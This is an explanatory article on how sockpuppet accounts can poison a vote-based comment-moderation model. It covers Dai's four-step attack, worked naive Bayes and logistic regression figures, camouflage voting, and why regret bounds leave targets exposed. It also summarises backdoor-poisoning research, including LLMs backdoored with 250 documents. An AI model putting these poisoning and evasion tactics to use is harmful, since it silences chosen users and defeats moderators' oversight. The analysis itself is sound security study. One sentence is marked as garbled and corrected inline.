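# Sockpuppet vote-pattern attacks on learned comment moderation

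## How a forum can learn from votes which comments to hide

Websites that let the public comment usually have moderators, who decide which comments to hide. On a busy site there are more comments than any team can read. Learned comment moderation uses software to find patterns in moderators' past decisions and apply them to comments that no moderator has read. Some of these systems use the wording of a comment, while others use the way readers vote on it. In a vote-based system, one person with several fake accounts can train the software to hide a comment that the moderators would have left up.

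The vote-based design at issue comes from Paul Christiano (2016), in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, a post on his blog. Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, but the post was about comment threads. GreaterWrong (2016), an alternative front end for the discussion forum LessWrong, lists it under 2 December 2016. LessWrong had temporarily disabled downvotes the day before, so how far a forum should lean on votes was a live question there. The proposal runs as follows:

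1. A trusted moderator reads a small share of the comments and decides, for each one, whether to hide it.
2. Readers vote comments up or down as they already do, including many comments that the moderator never opens.
3. A model learns from the comments that have both votes and a decision. For any other comment, it then predicts from the votes what the moderator would have decided.
4. The forum acts on the prediction, and hides a comment when the predicted chance of a hide action (a moderator's decision to remove a comment from normal view) is high enough.

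Christiano called this "virtual moderation". In *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2016) writes that trusted moderators would ideally read every comment closely, but this is too expensive, so they review a small subset and a prediction tool handles the rest.

This scheme uses votes only as evidence of what one trusted moderator would decide, whereas on most sites votes determine the outcome, or largely do. A reader asked Christiano about Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users gain moderating powers as their reputation grows. The reader had a high reputation on MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians that works the same way, and thought that high-reputation users there had become too quick to close questions that weren't purely technical. Christiano suggested using the votes of reputable users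 as one more input to the model, but still having it predict the trusted moderator's decisions. If those users' taste then drifts away from the moderator's, their votes will have less influence over what the forum hides, at least as long as the moderator keeps judging new comments.

The idea can work without machine learning. Dai compared Christiano's post to a 2015 post by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in which people bet on what moderators would decide if they reviewed a comment, and the betting odds replace the model's predictions. Christiano also thought that paid contractors could make the predictions. The attack, though, concerns the version with a trained model.

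### Labels, features and weights

A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers, and training means setting those numbers so that the formula's output comes close to known answers. Suppose a forum has three voters and its moderator has judged four comments.

| Comment | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Moderator's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A careful answer to a question | up (−1) | down (+1) | up (−1) | keep (0) |
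| 2. A personal insult | down (+1) | up (−1) | up (−1) | hide (1) |
| 3. An advertisement for pills | down (+1) | up (−1) | down (+1) | hide (1) |
| 4. A correction with a source | up (−1) | down (+1) | down (+1) | keep (0) |

The last column holds the labels, which are the moderator's actual decisions on the comments. The model is trained to match these labels. The entries under the three names are the features, or inputs to the model. Each feature records how one account voted on one comment: +1 for a downvote, −1 for an upvote, and 0 for no vote. Downvotes are positive because they ordinarily count towards hiding a comment.

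Every account has a weight, a number that sets how far and in which direction its vote moves the prediction. Training has to find these weights because they are not in the table.

The simplest formula that does the job is logistic regression. It first adds up the votes, each multiplied by the weight of the account that cast it:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the first account's vote, w₁ is its weight, and b is a baseline, the score of a comment on which nobody has voted. A second step squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

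P(hide) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives 50%. A score of 2 gives about 88%, and a score of −2 about 12%.

One common way to train such a model is to start every weight at zero and go through the labelled comments one at a time. After each comment the weight of every account that voted on it changes by

η × (label − P(hide)) × vote

where η, the learning rate, sets how large a step the model takes. The middle term is the model's error. If the prediction was already right, hardly anything moves; if it was badly wrong, the accounts whose votes pointed the right way gain and the others lose.

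In this example, η = 0.5 and the baseline stays at zero. On comment 1 the model starts at 50%, the moderator keeps the comment, and the error is −0.5. Ana and Cleo's upvotes matched the moderator's decision, so their weights rise to 0.25. Ben's downvote went against it, so his weight falls to −0.25. On comment 2 Cleo upvotes an insult that the moderator hides, and her weight drops nearly back to zero. After all four comments, Ana's weight is 0.74, Ben's is −0.74 and Cleo's is 0.04.

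Ben upvotes comments the moderator hides and downvotes comments the moderator keeps, so reliably that his votes are exactly as informative as Ana's, with the sign reversed. The model therefore treats his upvote as evidence for hiding a comment. Suppose Ben and Cleo upvote a fifth comment, which Ana hasn't seen. An ordinary tally would show two points in its favour. The model multiplies Ben's vote, coded as −1, by his weight of −0.74 and adds Cleo's negligible share. The resulting score of about 0.70 corresponds to a 67% chance that the moderator would hide the comment.

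A model that learns a separate weight for each account has an advantage over a tally, which counts every account's upvote by the same amount and in the same direction. A commenter under Dai's post asked whether such a system should give more weight to a member who agrees with the moderator 99% of the time. A model with separate weights does so without anyone having to decide it. The commenter added that the forum would still benefit overall even if this member spent the remaining 1% on malicious downvotes against someone they disliked. That is probably right when averaged over all comments, but it is less reassuring for the person being targeted.

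Four labels are far too few. A forum with thousands of accounts has thousands of weights to set, and the moderator can label comments only as fast as they can read them. Christiano saw this as a technical risk. The model would need semi-supervised learning, which means learning from a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones. Unlabelled comments are still of some use because they show which accounts tend to vote alike. The number of labels needed remained an open question. Another commenter under Dai's post thought that 100 to 1,000 trusted judgments might be too few, but still expected the necessary number to be manageable.

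Another objection was that LessWrong did not need virtual moderation, because one person could read and rate every comment, the forum had much less training data than a company like Reddit, and its users were clever enough to find an algorithm's weak points. The point about scale seems right to me for forums of LessWrong's size at the time. Virtual moderation makes most sense where there are too many comments for moderators to handle.

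[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "On scale the objection seems correct for a forum of that size, and virtual moderation makes most sense where the volume of comments really does defeat the moderators."]

### Why votes and not wording

Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, reported that The Washington Post received about a million comments a month and had built a tool called ModBot to filter them. ModBot learned from moderators' past decisions. It broke each comment into parts and scored those against the newspaper's discussion policy. When ModBot and a human moderator disagreed, engineers sent the comment to a moderator for review and fed the result back into ModBot.

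Christiano considered analyzing the text of comments but left that for the long run. He did not think the machine learning of 2016 was nearly good enough to judge a comment from its content, and he expected people to learn to game any features drawn from the text. He thought the main useful signal was what readers did with a comment. He acknowledged that virtual moderation can't work if readers supply no signal about which comments are worth showing.

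The first half of his reason is weaker now, because language models interpret text far better than anything available then. The second half still holds, since a spammer can reword a comment, but it also applies to votes, since a spammer with accounts can vote.

The "keep" and "hide" labels are less reliable than they look, whatever features the model uses. *Venire* (2024) describes a tool that predicts how each moderator on a team would respond to a case and lets a moderator call a panel of colleagues. People who tried it, acting as new moderators of the Reddit debating forum ChangeMyView, called panels when they were unsure of the right decision. One of them was unsure whether calling another user a Marxist was an insult. The same person described the model as "a distilled version of past moderation decisions". That description also fits Christiano's model, but his has a single trusted moderator,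 so there is no question of whose decisions to distil.

### The hub-and-spoke version

Greg Coppola's *A Hub-and-Spoke Model for Content-Moderation-at-Scale on an Information-Sharing Platform* (2020) describes nearly the same division of labour between the platform's editorial team (the hub) and its users (the spokes). Editors' ratings of messages as toxic or acceptable are the model's labels, and users' ratings are features. The main input is the anonymised identity of the users who gave those ratings, but the model may also use the message's text or image. Each new editor rating adds a training example, and each time a user marks a message as toxic, the model makes a new prediction about it. The platform removes a message only if editors have marked it as toxic or the model predicts a high enough probability that they would.

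Coppola's design depends on at least one reliable user, and preferably several, flagging every toxic message they see. He believed that too many people on existing platforms rate things as toxic, so he did not expect a shortage of flags. Such over-flagging is a reason to care about who is flagging.

Coppola built a much simpler system, which counted how often users had flagged an article and used the count to decide which articles the editors should review first. He reported no measurements but promised them for later. The paper therefore shows that someone else found the design attractive, but not whether it works. The system he built also lacks the feature that matters most for the attack, a separate weight for each account, and a human still makes every decision.

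### Fake accounts and poisoned data

Giving each account a separate weight only makes sense if the account represents a person with fairly steady habits, which may not be true of a sockpuppet. *An Army of Me* (2017), a study of nine online discussion communities, defines a sockpuppet as an account whose controller also controls at least one other account.

 

*Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) adds that the accounts must be in use at the same time at some point, which distinguishes sockpuppetry from ban evasion, where someone opens a new account after losing the old one. Not every sockpuppet is malicious, but the relevant ones here are accounts that one person or group secretly runs to gain influence.

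Sockpuppets don't always support each other. In *An Army of Me*, one account in a pair supported the other 30% of the time and attacked it 10% of the time, but mostly the two stayed neutral. Those figures describe what the accounts wrote, and votes may well differ, but a forum that searches only for accounts that support each other will miss some sockpuppets.

Sockpuppet voting is a kind of Sybil attack, in which someone gains influence over a system by creating many false identities. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* studied the problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers cooperate without a central server and guard against faulty members by relying on several at once. That protection fails if one party secretly controls those several members. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.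 A forum's operator is a central authority, but an operator who gives an account to anyone with an email address does little to verify that each account belongs to a different person.

Data poisoning means changing what a model learns by influencing its training data. It changes the model's weights, and therefore its predictions for future comments, whereas ordinary vote fraud changes the tally of one comment. Under virtual moderation, anyone with an account can attempt poisoning, because they can supply both votes and comments for the moderator to judge. Within a week of Christiano's post, Dai pointed out how a few sockpuppets could use both to train the model to associate a fixed pattern of votes with "hide".

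## The 2016 attack that teaches a model to read a vote pattern as hide

Dai's attack requires no access to the model and no knowledge of its weights. It has four steps:

1. The attacker opens several sockpuppet accounts.
2. The attacker finds comments that the moderator is sure to hide, or posts some.
3. The sockpuppets vote on all of those comments in a fixed pattern. Account 1 always upvotes, account 2 always downvotes, and so on. As the moderator hides the comments, the model comes to associate those votes with hiding.
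4. When the attacker wants to get rid of somebody else's comment, the sockpuppets cast the same votes on it.

The attack first appeared in a comment on Christiano's proposal. The evidence that Dai wrote the comment is that Christiano, in a reply under Dai's post of 8 December 2016, mentions "the security problem you identified in my proposal".

This attack suits someone who wants to hide comments of their choice on a forum that otherwise keeps working. Someone who only wanted to wreck the forum could flood it with rubbish and ignore the votes. Dai thought that real attackers often want to hide particular comments and can often post comments as well as vote. Christiano replied that votes under an attacker's control can't hurt the model's predictions much on average, but this attacker cares about only a handful of comments.

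### Three sockpuppets against five honest upvotes

Naive Bayes is a prediction method that needs only counts, so it suits a calculation by hand better than logistic regression does. For each account, it compares how often a given vote turned up on comments the moderator hid with how often the same vote turned up on comments the moderator left showing. The ratio between the two is the evidence that the vote carries. The method starts from the prior odds, meaning the odds of hiding before anyone has voted, and multiplies in one ratio per vote:

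odds of hiding = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

r = P(this vote | hidden) / P(this vote | shown)

The multiplication is the naive part because it is correct only if accounts vote independently of one another on comments that got the same decision from the moderator.

Suppose the moderator has judged 200 comments, showing 150 and hiding 50. The attacker planted 40 of those 50. Each sockpuppet cast its usual vote on the 40 planted comments and voted on nothing else. Raw counts would give 40/50 divided by 0/150, which is infinite, so one sockpuppet vote would settle any case. Add-one smoothing prevents this by adding one imaginary comment for each possible vote (up, down and no vote), so that each total grows by three:

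r = (41/53) / (1/153) ≈ 118

A sockpuppet's usual vote therefore favours hiding by about 118 to 1.

The target is a good comment with five upvotes from honest members, each of which favours showing it by 4 to 1. A member's upvote has roughly that ratio if the member upvoted 22 of the 150 shown comments and one of the 50 hidden ones. The moderator hid 50 comments and showed 150, so the prior odds of hiding are 1 to 3. For simplicity, this example treats not voting on the target as no evidence either way. Before the sockpuppets arrive, the odds of hiding are 1 to 3 × 4⁵, or 1 to 3,072, a chance of 0.03%.

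If the attacker has trained one sockpuppet, its vote multiplies the odds of hiding the comment by 118, which raises the probability to 3.7%. A second sockpuppet multiplies the odds by 118 again, raising the probability to 82%, and a third raises it to 99.8%. If a forum hides comments only above 90%, the attacker therefore needs three sockpuppets.

The sockpuppet's vote is about thirty times as strong as the honest member's because its record matches the moderator's decisions much more closely. An honest member votes on a fraction of the comments and sometimes disagrees with the moderator. The sockpuppet has voted on four fifths of the comments the moderator hid and on none that the moderator kept. This is easy for the attacker, who also wrote the comments it voted on.

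The ratio does not depend on whether an account's usual vote is up or down. If the three accounts vote up, down and up, the target ends with seven upvotes and one downvote, a visible score of +6, but the forum still hides it. Each of the sockpuppets' upvotes counts as much towards hiding the target as their downvote does. Ben's upvotes in the earlier example counted towards hiding for the same reason, although he did not adopt his voting habit to manipulate the model, as the sockpuppets did.

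### Counting the same evidence three times

The three sockpuppets voted on the same 40 comments, so their votes aren't independent. Once the model has the first account's vote, the other two add no information. A model that treated the three as a single voter would keep the ratio at 118 and the chance at 3.7%, however many accounts the attacker had. Naive Bayes counts the same evidence three times, which cubes the ratio to about 1.7 million and raises the chance from 3.7% to 99.8%.

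The same mistake spoils predictions for comments that the sockpuppets ignore. With smoothing over up, down and no vote, naive Bayes can also use the absence of a vote as evidence. Each sockpuppet cast no vote on all 150 shown comments but on only 10 hidden ones, so its silence favours showing by (151/153)/(11/53), or about 4.8 to 1. The moderator hid 10 of the 160 comments without sockpuppet votes, or about 6%. With one sockpuppet in the data, naive Bayes puts the chance that such a comment should be hidden at 6.5%, close to the actual rate. With three, it multiplies their ratios together and gets 0.3%. Genuine insults and advertisements would then need far more honest downvotes before the forum hid them, which somebody would probably notice.

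Logistic regression behaves differently because it fits all the weights jointly. The size of each weight change depends on the model's error on a comment, which is the same for every account that voted on it. When three sockpuppets vote on a planted comment, their weights move together and the prediction gets close to "hide" sooner, so the error on the next planted comment is smaller. The accounts end up with a combined weight slightly larger than one of them would have had alone.

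The table compares the two methods on the same target. For logistic regression, the learning rate is 0.5 and the baseline is fixed at −1.10, the score for odds of 1 to 3. Each honest upvote subtracts 1.39 from the score, which again corresponds to a ratio of 4 to 1. No honest member votes on the planted comments.

| Trained sockpuppets | Chance of hiding, naive Bayes | Chance of hiding, logistic regression |
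|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 82% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 5.4% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 17% |

Joint fitting removes most of the benefit of adding accounts. Their combined weight still grows, but roughly with the logarithm of their number, from about 3.9 for one account to 5.2 for three and 6.5 for ten.

It doesn't make the forum safe, though. The results in that table depend heavily on the target's five honest upvotes, and many comments never get five votes. Against a target with two honest upvotes, three sockpuppets reach 78% under logistic regression, and one reaches about 50%. An attacker who votes before many people have read the comment has few honest votes to overcome under either method.

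### Planting, finding and camouflage

Dai's second step lets the attacker find bad comments instead of posting them. Finding them takes less work and leaves fewer traces, but it teaches a jointly fitted model much less, because honest members also downvote bad comments.

If several regulars have already downvoted a crude insult, the model might predict a 95% chance that the moderator will hide it. When the moderator does, the error is 0.05, and a learning rate of 0.5 moves a sockpuppet's weight by 0.025. For a planted comment with no other votes, the model starts at 25%, so a hide produces an error of 0.75 and moves the weight by 0.375, fifteen times as far. The weight moves less on the insult because the model could already predict the hide from the honest downvotes.

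Naive Bayes offers no such protection. It calculates each account's ratio separately, so honest downvotes on a comment don't lower the sockpuppets' ratios. Suppose the attacker plants nothing and votes on the 10 comments that the moderator would have hidden anyway. The ratio is then (11/13)/(1/153), or about 129, and three accounts still raise the target's probability of being hidden to 99.3%, even though the prior odds drop to 1 to 15.

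An attacker facing logistic regression therefore wants comments that are bad enough for the moderator to hide but that honest members don't vote on. A follow-up in the same thread described how the attacker could use simple AI techniques to generate so much spam that regular users tire of downvoting it, leaving the model only the sockpuppets' votes to learn from. This spam doesn't have to sell anything or get anyone to click a link, so it is harder to recognise than ordinary spam. The attacker can also post it from an account that doesn't vote on it, so banning the poster doesn't change the voters' weights.

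A commenter with experience moderating forums wrote under Dai's post that most attackers aren't very sophisticated, and didn't consider the security concerns a huge issue. Christiano shared that intuition for the time being, but he expected sophisticated manipulation to become easier as AI improved. He also hoped that similar systems would one day handle much more important discussions than comment threads.

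A sockpuppet that votes only on rubbish comments is easy to spot, and three that vote on exactly the same ones are even easier. The attacker can disguise them with camouflage votes, which are ordinary-looking votes that the sockpuppets cast on other comments. How much these votes hinder the attacker depends on the account's usual vote and on the model.

- **An account that downvotes planted comments** can upvote good ones for free. Under naive Bayes, its downvote has still never appeared on a shown comment, so the ratio for that downvote stays at 118. Its history looks like that of a diligent member.
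- **An account that upvotes planted comments** has a harder time. If it also upvotes 20 of the 150 shown comments, the ratio for its upvote falls to (41/53)/(21/153), or about 5.6. It could downvote good comments instead and keep its 118, but an account that upvotes spam and downvotes careful answers is an odd sight.

If the two upvoting accounts in the up-down-up trio each use 20 camouflage upvotes, the chance of hiding the target falls from 99.8% to 55%. An attacker who faces naive Bayes and worries about detection would do better to have every account downvote, though this lowers the target's visible score.

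Camouflage weakens the attack less under logistic regression, as long as the attacker upvotes popular comments. An upvote on a comment that five honest members have also upvoted barely changes the model, because it already correctly predicts "keep". With three trained sockpuppets, one such vote lowers the account's weight of about 1.7 by less than 0.001.

Both methods treat each account's vote as a separate piece of evidence. A decision tree or a neural network can also learn from combinations of votes, so the fixed pattern Dai describes is more useful against them. Three accounts that vote up or down can produce eight combinations, and ten accounts can produce 1,024. If the model learns that one combination means "hide", each account can vote as it likes on other comments, as long as the full combination never appears on a comment that the moderator keeps.

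### A backdoor with correct labels

In machine-learning security, the vote pattern is called a backdoor trigger, an input pattern that a poisoned model has learned to associate with the attacker's chosen output. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) defines such attacks for text classifiers, and its definition also fits vote patterns well. The attacker adds a small number of poisoned examples to the training data. Each contains the trigger and has content that matches its label. The trained classifier then gives that same label to any input containing the trigger and classifies everything else correctly.

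On the forum, the label is "hide", the poisoned examples are the planted comments, and the trigger is the sockpuppets' votes. Logistic regression comes close to meeting the last part of the definition if missing votes are coded as zero, but naive Bayes does not, because it treats a sockpuppet's missing vote as evidence.

Much of the research on backdoors concerns attacks that need false labels. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) distinguishes dirty-label attacks, where the attacker changes the labels of poisoned examples, from clean-label attacks, where the labels are correct. Its example of a dirty label is a tweet full of hate speech labeled "no hate speech". Anyone who sees that tweet while inspecting the training data can tell that the label is wrong.

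Under virtual moderation there is no such tweet to find. The moderator reads a planted comment and correctly hides it as rubbish. A second moderator who checked all 200 decisions would agree with them, including the 40 that did the damage. The false information is in who voted and why, which a review of decisions doesn't cover.

*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* notes that researchers generally believe clean-label attacks are harder to carry out, because the content of a poisoned example already fits its label. A text classifier can learn to recognise hate speech from the hateful words without using the trigger. A forum attacker who relies on existing comments with honest downvotes faces the same difficulty.

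Christiano's model takes votes as input and never processes the text, so it can't attribute a moderator's decision to the insult or advertisement in a planted comment. If the comment has no honest votes, the model has only the sockpuppets' votes to go on. Leaving out the text stopped people from gaming a comment's wording, but it also removed the alternative explanation that makes clean-label attacks hard elsewhere. A model that used both votes and text could learn to attribute the decision to the text. How much this would help depends on whether the attacker can write comments that a moderator recognises as bad but the model doesn't.

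A similar, older attack targets recommender systems. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021) describe "shilling" as lying to a recommender system so that it recommends products the attacker favours. A shill can falsely rate the product itself, whereas the sockpuppets' votes on planted comments have no connection with the target, which may not have been written yet when the model is trained.

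### A fake-news detector and an unmodified target

In an early experiment with a similar goal, *Adversarial Data Poisoning for Fake News Detection*, Siciliano, Maiano and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker could make a detector classify a true article as fake without changing the article. They considered an online detector, which keeps retraining as news arrives. In each round, new articles join the pool, the attacker adds some poisoned ones, and the detector updates on a sample of the whole pool.

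The test itself was much simpler than that setting. Siciliano and colleagues generated 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1, each standing for an article, and split them into two classes at 0.5. They trained two logistic regressions on these. The linear version used the number x alone, and the quadratic version also used x², which lets its predictions bend. They then tried two kinds of poison:

- **Most Confidence Mislabeling** adds an example that the model classifies with great confidence, but gives it the opposite label.
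- **Target Label Flipping** adds an exact copy of the target with the opposite label.

Siciliano and colleagues measured how many poisoned examples it took to change the model's classification of the target. Most Confidence Mislabeling changed the linear model's classification with fewer poisoned examples. The quadratic model withstood that attack but was more vulnerable to Target Label Flipping. In an illustration with 1,000 poisoned examples, the quadratic model fit the mislabelled points and still classified the target correctly, but mislabelled copies of the target made both models misclassify it. The researchers attributed the difference to the quadratic model's extra flexibility, which let it fit the poisoned examples without changing its classification of the target.

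This is weak evidence about real detectors because each "article" was a single number. Siciliano and colleagues described their work as a position paper with preliminary results and left tests on real news datasets for later. The results do show that a more flexible model can be more resistant to one kind of poisoning and more vulnerable to another.

It also differs from Dai's attack in both the poisoning and the trigger. Both of its poisons need false labels, which a forum attacker can't supply while an honest moderator makes the decisions. In the detector experiment, the target's input is unchanged, so there is no trigger. Dai's attacker adds votes to the target without changing its words, and votes are the model's input. This makes the forum attack easier in one respect, because the attacker only has to change how the model classifies a comment with the sockpuppets' votes added to five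 honest upvotes, not one with the honest upvotes alone.

### How few poisoned examples are enough

Under naive Bayes, a bigger forum does not dilute the attack. Suppose the moderator has judged ten times as many honest comments, with 1,500 shown and 100 hidden, and the attacker still has only 40 planted comments among the decisions. The planted share of the training data falls from 20% (40 of 200) to 2.4%. But a sockpuppet's vote now favours hiding by (41/143)/(1/1,503), or about 431 to 1, and two sockpuppets give the target a 94% chance of being hidden, up from 82%. Each extra shown comment on which the sockpuppet did not vote makes its vote look like a more reliable sign that a comment should be hidden.

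Large language models show a comparable pattern. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The backdoor counted as working if the trained model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

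Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adjust a trained model's behaviour, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. A language model is very different from a table of votes, so a forum can't assume that the figure of 250 applies to it. But the finding is evidence against the idea that honest data will cancel out a fixed amount of poison.

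Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors. In the logistic model of votes, such training alone wouldn't weaken the backdoor, because an account that doesn't vote has an input of zero and its weight doesn't change. Sockpuppets can therefore stop voting for a year and return with the same influence, unless the forum discards old data or lets weights decay.

The lowest possible number is one, and for some models one is enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single poisoned example can install a backdoor in a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs as the vote model does. The attacker doesn't need to know any individual training example, only some general facts such as the size of the training set and the settings of the training method. The poisoned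 example does have to be long enough, where length means the square root of the sum of its squared inputs. The proof requires a length r of more than

½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

where n is the number of training examples, R is the greatest length of any of them, τ limits how closely the clean examples line up with the poisoned one, and C sets how heavily training penalises errors.

Sockpuppets that vote only on planted comments favour the attacker. Their votes overlap with nobody else's data, so τ is zero and the required length shrinks to 1/√C. Each vote is +1 or −1, so a pattern of k votes has length √k. With C = 1, two accounts would be enough. Peinemann and colleagues also proved that when there is no overlap, the poisoned linear model makes the same predictions on clean data as an unpoisoned one, so testing its accuracy on ordinary comments would not reveal the poisoning. They did not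 study whether a defender could spot the poisoned example.

The second half of their attack is harder to carry out on a forum. To set off the backdoor, Peinemann and colleagues multiply the poisoned pattern by the largest score the model can produce and add the result to a new input. A sockpuppet can't multiply its vote, because each account votes once per comment. One planted comment would shift the target's score by about 1, which is enough to change a close decision but not a clear one. To change a clear decision, the attacker needs many planted comments or many accounts.

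The model trains only on comments the moderator has labelled, so the attacker has to post more comments than end up in the training data. If the moderator reads a random tenth of everything, the attacker has to post about 400 comments to get 40 labelled. If the forum grows tenfold and the moderator's reading time doesn't, that becomes about 4,000. Language models lack this protection in the main stage of their training, because they learn by predicting text that nobody has to label first. The forum's protection depends on the moderator picking comments at random. If the moderator works from a queue of reported comments, the sockpuppets can report the planted ones, and the attacker may only have to write 40.

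## The regret-bound defence and what it leaves exposed

When a reader asked Christiano why he thought machine learning would withstand a determined adversary, he cited a result from learning theory. For any fixed sequence of comments, a suitable learning method predicts nearly as well as the best predictor in some class. If the class includes a predictor that gives every sockpuppet zero weight, the method does nearly as well as if the sockpuppets had been identified and ignored. Christiano said that this argument had "no real threat model", meaning no description of who the attacker is and what they can do.

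A forum with a regret bound would not have to catch any sockpuppets. The theorem behind the bound is correct, but Dai's attack can succeed even when the bound holds.

### Regret and its bound

Regret is a learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed predictor in a comparison class, on the same sequence:

R = Σ |pₜ − yₜ| − minᵢ Σ |fᵢₜ − yₜ|

Both sums run over all T comments. The learner predicts a probability pₜ that the moderator will hide comment t, predictor i predicts fᵢₜ, and the label yₜ is 1 for hide and 0 for keep. If the learner predicts a 70% chance that the moderator will hide a comment and the moderator keeps it, the learner's loss is 0.7. If a forum hid each comment at random with the predicted probability, the total loss would be the expected number of errors.

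In *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi call this approach the prediction of individual sequences. It needs no probabilistic model of the outcomes, and it measures a forecaster by its total loss over many rounds. This suits a forum with sockpuppets because their votes follow whatever plan the attacker chooses.

The standard method is exponential weights. Its weights apply to whole predictors rather than accounts, so "credit" is a less confusing word for them here.

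1. Every one of the N predictors starts with a credit of 1.
2. For each comment, the learner averages the predictors' predictions in proportion to their credit.
3. After the moderator's decision, the learner multiplies each predictor's credit by e^(−η × loss), where η is the learning rate.

The proof follows the total credit, which starts at N. After T comments it is at least the credit of the best predictor, e^(−ηL*), where L* is that predictor's total loss. In each round the total shrinks by at least a factor of e^(−η × learner's loss + η²/8), so a learner with heavy losses would drive the total below what the best predictor alone still holds. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

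R ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term is the cost of finding the best predictor, and the second is the cost of reacting too strongly to single comments. The best choice of η makes them equal, and the bound becomes

R ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

With 10,000 comments and 1,000 predictors, η is about 0.074 and the bound is about 186 errors more than the best predictor makes.

The lecture notes *Online Learning* distinguish regret against the best single predictor from regret against the best fixed mixture of predictors. With the loss used here, the two regrets are equal because a mixture's loss is the average of its members' losses.

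The forum doesn't know which accounts are sockpuppets, so the class has to contain a predictor that ignores them, whichever accounts they turn out to be. One way to ensure this is to include a predictor for every possible set of trusted accounts. Ten accounts give 1,024 such sets, so the 1,000 predictors in the example are roughly enough for ten accounts. With 1,000 accounts there are 2^1,000 sets, and the bound for 10,000 comments rises to about 1,862 errors. Each new account, including each new sockpuppet, doubles the number of sets. Methods that adjust the accounts' weights directly, such as logistic regression, don't need this list, and their bounds depend on the size of the weights and the number of votes.

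### Twenty comments among ten thousand

An attacker who wants to hide 20 particular comments needs the learner to make 20 errors out of 10,000. The bound allows 186 even if the best predictor makes none, so the learner could wrongly hide all 20 and stay within the bound.

A longer sequence improves the average but doesn't help the people whose comments are removed. With a million comments, the bound falls from 1.9% of comments to 0.19%, but the number of errors it allows rises from 186 to about 1,858.

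An attacker can't necessarily choose where the learner's errors fall, even if the bound leaves room for 20 of them. Suppose that one of the 1,000 predictors follows the sockpuppets and the others ignore them. As with logistic regression, planted comments that honest members downvote do little for the attacker. Every predictor gets them right, so the one that follows the sockpuppets still has only a thousandth of the credit, and the learner's prediction hardly moves when that predictor predicts "hide" for the target. To do better, the attacker needs planted comments that the other predictors get wrong.

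### An attacker who writes part of the sequence

Suppose the attacker posts 1,000 comments that the moderator will hide but no honest member votes on. The sockpuppets vote on all of them in their fixed pattern. An honest-only predictor has no votes to use, so it must give the same answer for every comment. If that answer is 50%, its total loss is 500. A predictor that follows the sockpuppets makes no errors.

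The attacker then uses the pattern on 500 good comments by other people. The honest-only predictor gets all of these right from the honest votes alone, while the sockpuppet-following predictor gets them all wrong.

| Predictor | Errors on 1,000 planted comments | Errors on 500 targets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest votes only | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Follows the sockpuppets | 0 | 500 | 500 |

A learner that follows the sockpuppets throughout wrongly hides 500 good comments but has zero regret. It does exactly as well as a forum that ignored every sockpuppet. The regret bound would allow another 186 errors.

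The honest-only predictor could avoid its 500 errors by always predicting "hide" for comments without votes. But then the forum would also hide every good comment that nobody had voted on yet.

Suppose exponential weights runs with η at 0.074 on one predictor that follows the sockpuppets and 999 that follow only honest voters, all equally good on the remaining 8,500 comments. After the planted comments, the sockpuppet follower would have made 500 fewer errors than the others and would hold nearly all the weight. Each wrongly hidden target reduces that lead by one, and the learner's prediction stays above 90% until the lead falls to about 122. By then the forum would have hidden about 380 targets, even though the moderator corrected each decision and the learner updated on each correction.

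Christiano's bound holds "for any fixed sequence", so it compares the learner with other predictors on the sequence that actually occurred, including the attacker's comments. It leaves open how the forum would have compared if the attacker had never posted.

### Is the worst case any worse?

Christiano accepted that an attacker who controls content can make the prediction problem harder, but pointed out that the attack probably causes the forum less total loss than the same amount of spam without the vote pattern. The example supports this. Without sockpuppet votes, the forum would face 1,000 bad comments with no evidence that they were bad, and would make about 500 errors. With the votes, it learns to hide the spam and makes about 500 errors elsewhere.

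However, the loss function counts those errors equally, even though some leave junk on the forum and others remove good comments that the attacker picked.

A forum could count a wrongful hide as ten errors. The honest-only predictor's loss in the example would stay at 500, since it wrongly hides nothing. Because a single loss can now be as large as ten, the allowance for regret also grows tenfold, to about 1,859. The learner's total loss can then be at most about 2,359, which allows about 236 wrongful hides, compared with 686 under equal counting. This is an improvement, but the limit is still far above the 20 wrongful hides that an attacker with 20 targets would need.

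The example depends on comments that have no honest votes. The flood of bland, machine-written spam would give the attacker these comments, because regular members tire of downvoting it. The critic in the thread argued that treating new accounts with suspicion wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker can create accounts in advance and wait until they are no longer new.

Bland filler may be especially hard for readers to police. A moderator of the technology forum Hacker News, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, thought spam could kill the site if it grew by orders of magnitude, but thought the community was already pretty good at flagging bad actors. The moderator found low-quality comments by people who weren't bad actors a much harder problem. An attacker who imitates ordinary dull comments would be hiding among those comments. This is only one moderator's impression, but it fits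 the critic's worry.

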